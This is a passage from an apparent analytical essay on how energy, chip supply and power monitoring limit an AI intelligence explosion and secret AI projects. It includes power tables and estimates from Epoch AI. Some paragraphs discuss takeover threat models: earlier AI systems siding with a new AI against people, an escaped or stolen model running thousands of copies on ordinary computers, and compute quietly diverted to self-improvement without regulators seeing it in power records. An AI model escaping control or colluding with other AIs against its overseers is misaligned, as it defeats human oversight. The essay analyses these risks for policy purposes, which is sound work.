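Limits matter more for an intelligence explosion that includes better chips, because conventional silicon can only improve so far and new designs take months to manufacture. If AI systems also ran the mines, factories and power stations, total growth could be far larger, but each doubling would require new physical equipment. Energy supply, land and waste heat would eventually limit the speed of that growth.

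Forethought expects limits such as power to slow AI progress over the next decade but not stop it. If training runs grow another 10,000-fold in that time and algorithms improve 1,000-fold, effective training compute rises ten-million-fold, an average of fivefold a year. It now grows more than tenfold a year.

Slower progress would give people time to improve their defences. Cannell argues that each year without an intelligence explosion makes one harder, because a new AI has to outdo a civilisation that already uses the previous ones. The delay helps only if people control those earlier systems. If they sided with the new AI, as Karnofsky supposes, the delay would have strengthened the attackers.

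### Whether a small project could stay hidden

Energy limits also affect who could build a dangerous system. The table shows the power needed to train a model in 90 days on 2026 chips, assuming they run at their peak 16-bit speed of 1.6×10¹⁸ FLOP/s per megawatt. Real training runs reach only part of that speed, so they would need more power.

| FLOP for training | Power for 90 days | Comparison |
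|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 80 kW | 32 GPUs |
| 10²⁶ | 8 MW | A small data centre |
| 10²⁸ | 800 MW | San Diego's average use |
| 10³⁰ | 80 GW | More than all data centres used in 2025 |

Nobody could secretly train Karnofsky's model, because it takes 10³⁰ FLOP, but the equipment needed at the low end of Cannell's range would fit in a few cabinets. A developer could also work more slowly with fewer chips. One megawatt of these chips supplies 10²⁶ FLOP in two years if they run at full speed throughout.

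Anyone who wanted a large share of the world's chips would have trouble acquiring them secretly. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The remaining 29 per cent comes to almost 6 million H100-equivalents, so a secret project that needed a million would have to acquire more than a sixth of them.

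Any threshold would also become outdated. At recent rates of progress in algorithms and chips, the power needed for a given result falls about 4.2-fold a year. A model that takes 100 megawatts to train this year would take 24 next year and a little over 1 megawatt in three years. The price of using AI at a given level of performance has fallen even faster, by 13-fold a year since 2023 according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, although lower prices don't always mean lower energy use.

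Running a finished model takes much less power than training one. A thief who copied a human-level model could use one megawatt to run 100 copies if each needed 10 kilowatts, or about 7,000 if each needed 143 watts. Karnofsky worries about a world where people have built human-level AI but run little of it, because ordinary computers could then support a large population of AIs as soon as one escaped. He quotes Shulman, who describes this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Limits on power for training give no protection in this case, because the model has already been trained.

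### Power use as a warning to regulators

Large sites are hard to hide from their electricity suppliers, and outsiders can use the amount of power a site uses to estimate how many chips it has. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes how its analysts do this for OpenAI's data centres. Suppose OpenAI adds 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sells equal numbers of H100s and older A100s. Each H100 uses 1,500 watts, including its supporting equipment, and each A100 uses 1,000. If OpenAI buys the same mix as everyone else, 60 megawatts go to 40,000 H100s and 40 megawatts to 40,000 A100s.

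The estimate is only as accurate as the assumed mix of chips, since newer chips do more computation per watt. Nobody can tell from electricity bills what the chips are computing, either. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 44 per cent of its computing capacity to run models for users and the rest for training and experiments. A company could shift capacity from serving customers to an attempt at AI self-improvement without drawing more power.

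Monitoring the grid's total consumption would be even less informative. AI developers may outbid cryptocurrency miners for electricity, and a project that took over a miner's power supply would leave the total unchanged. The project would still have to bring in new chips, because specialised mining chips can't train AI models. Regulators would learn more from power records and chip sales together than from either alone.

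In the online debate, a supporter of power monitoring thought it would reduce the risk from small projects that suddenly became very capable. A critic agreed that a supercomputer can't be hidden from energy companies, but had never expected the danger to come from a secret project in a basement. Regulators can easily find the largest AI sites, which already appear in public rankings, but they can't learn from electricity use whether the owners can control their models.

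How well monitoring will work depends on how efficient hardware becomes. If machines never become much more efficient than the brain, 300 million human-level minds will need about 6 gigawatts, which somebody will notice. If Yudkowsky is right that hardware could be half a million times more efficient than the brain, ten billion such minds could run on 400 kilowatts.
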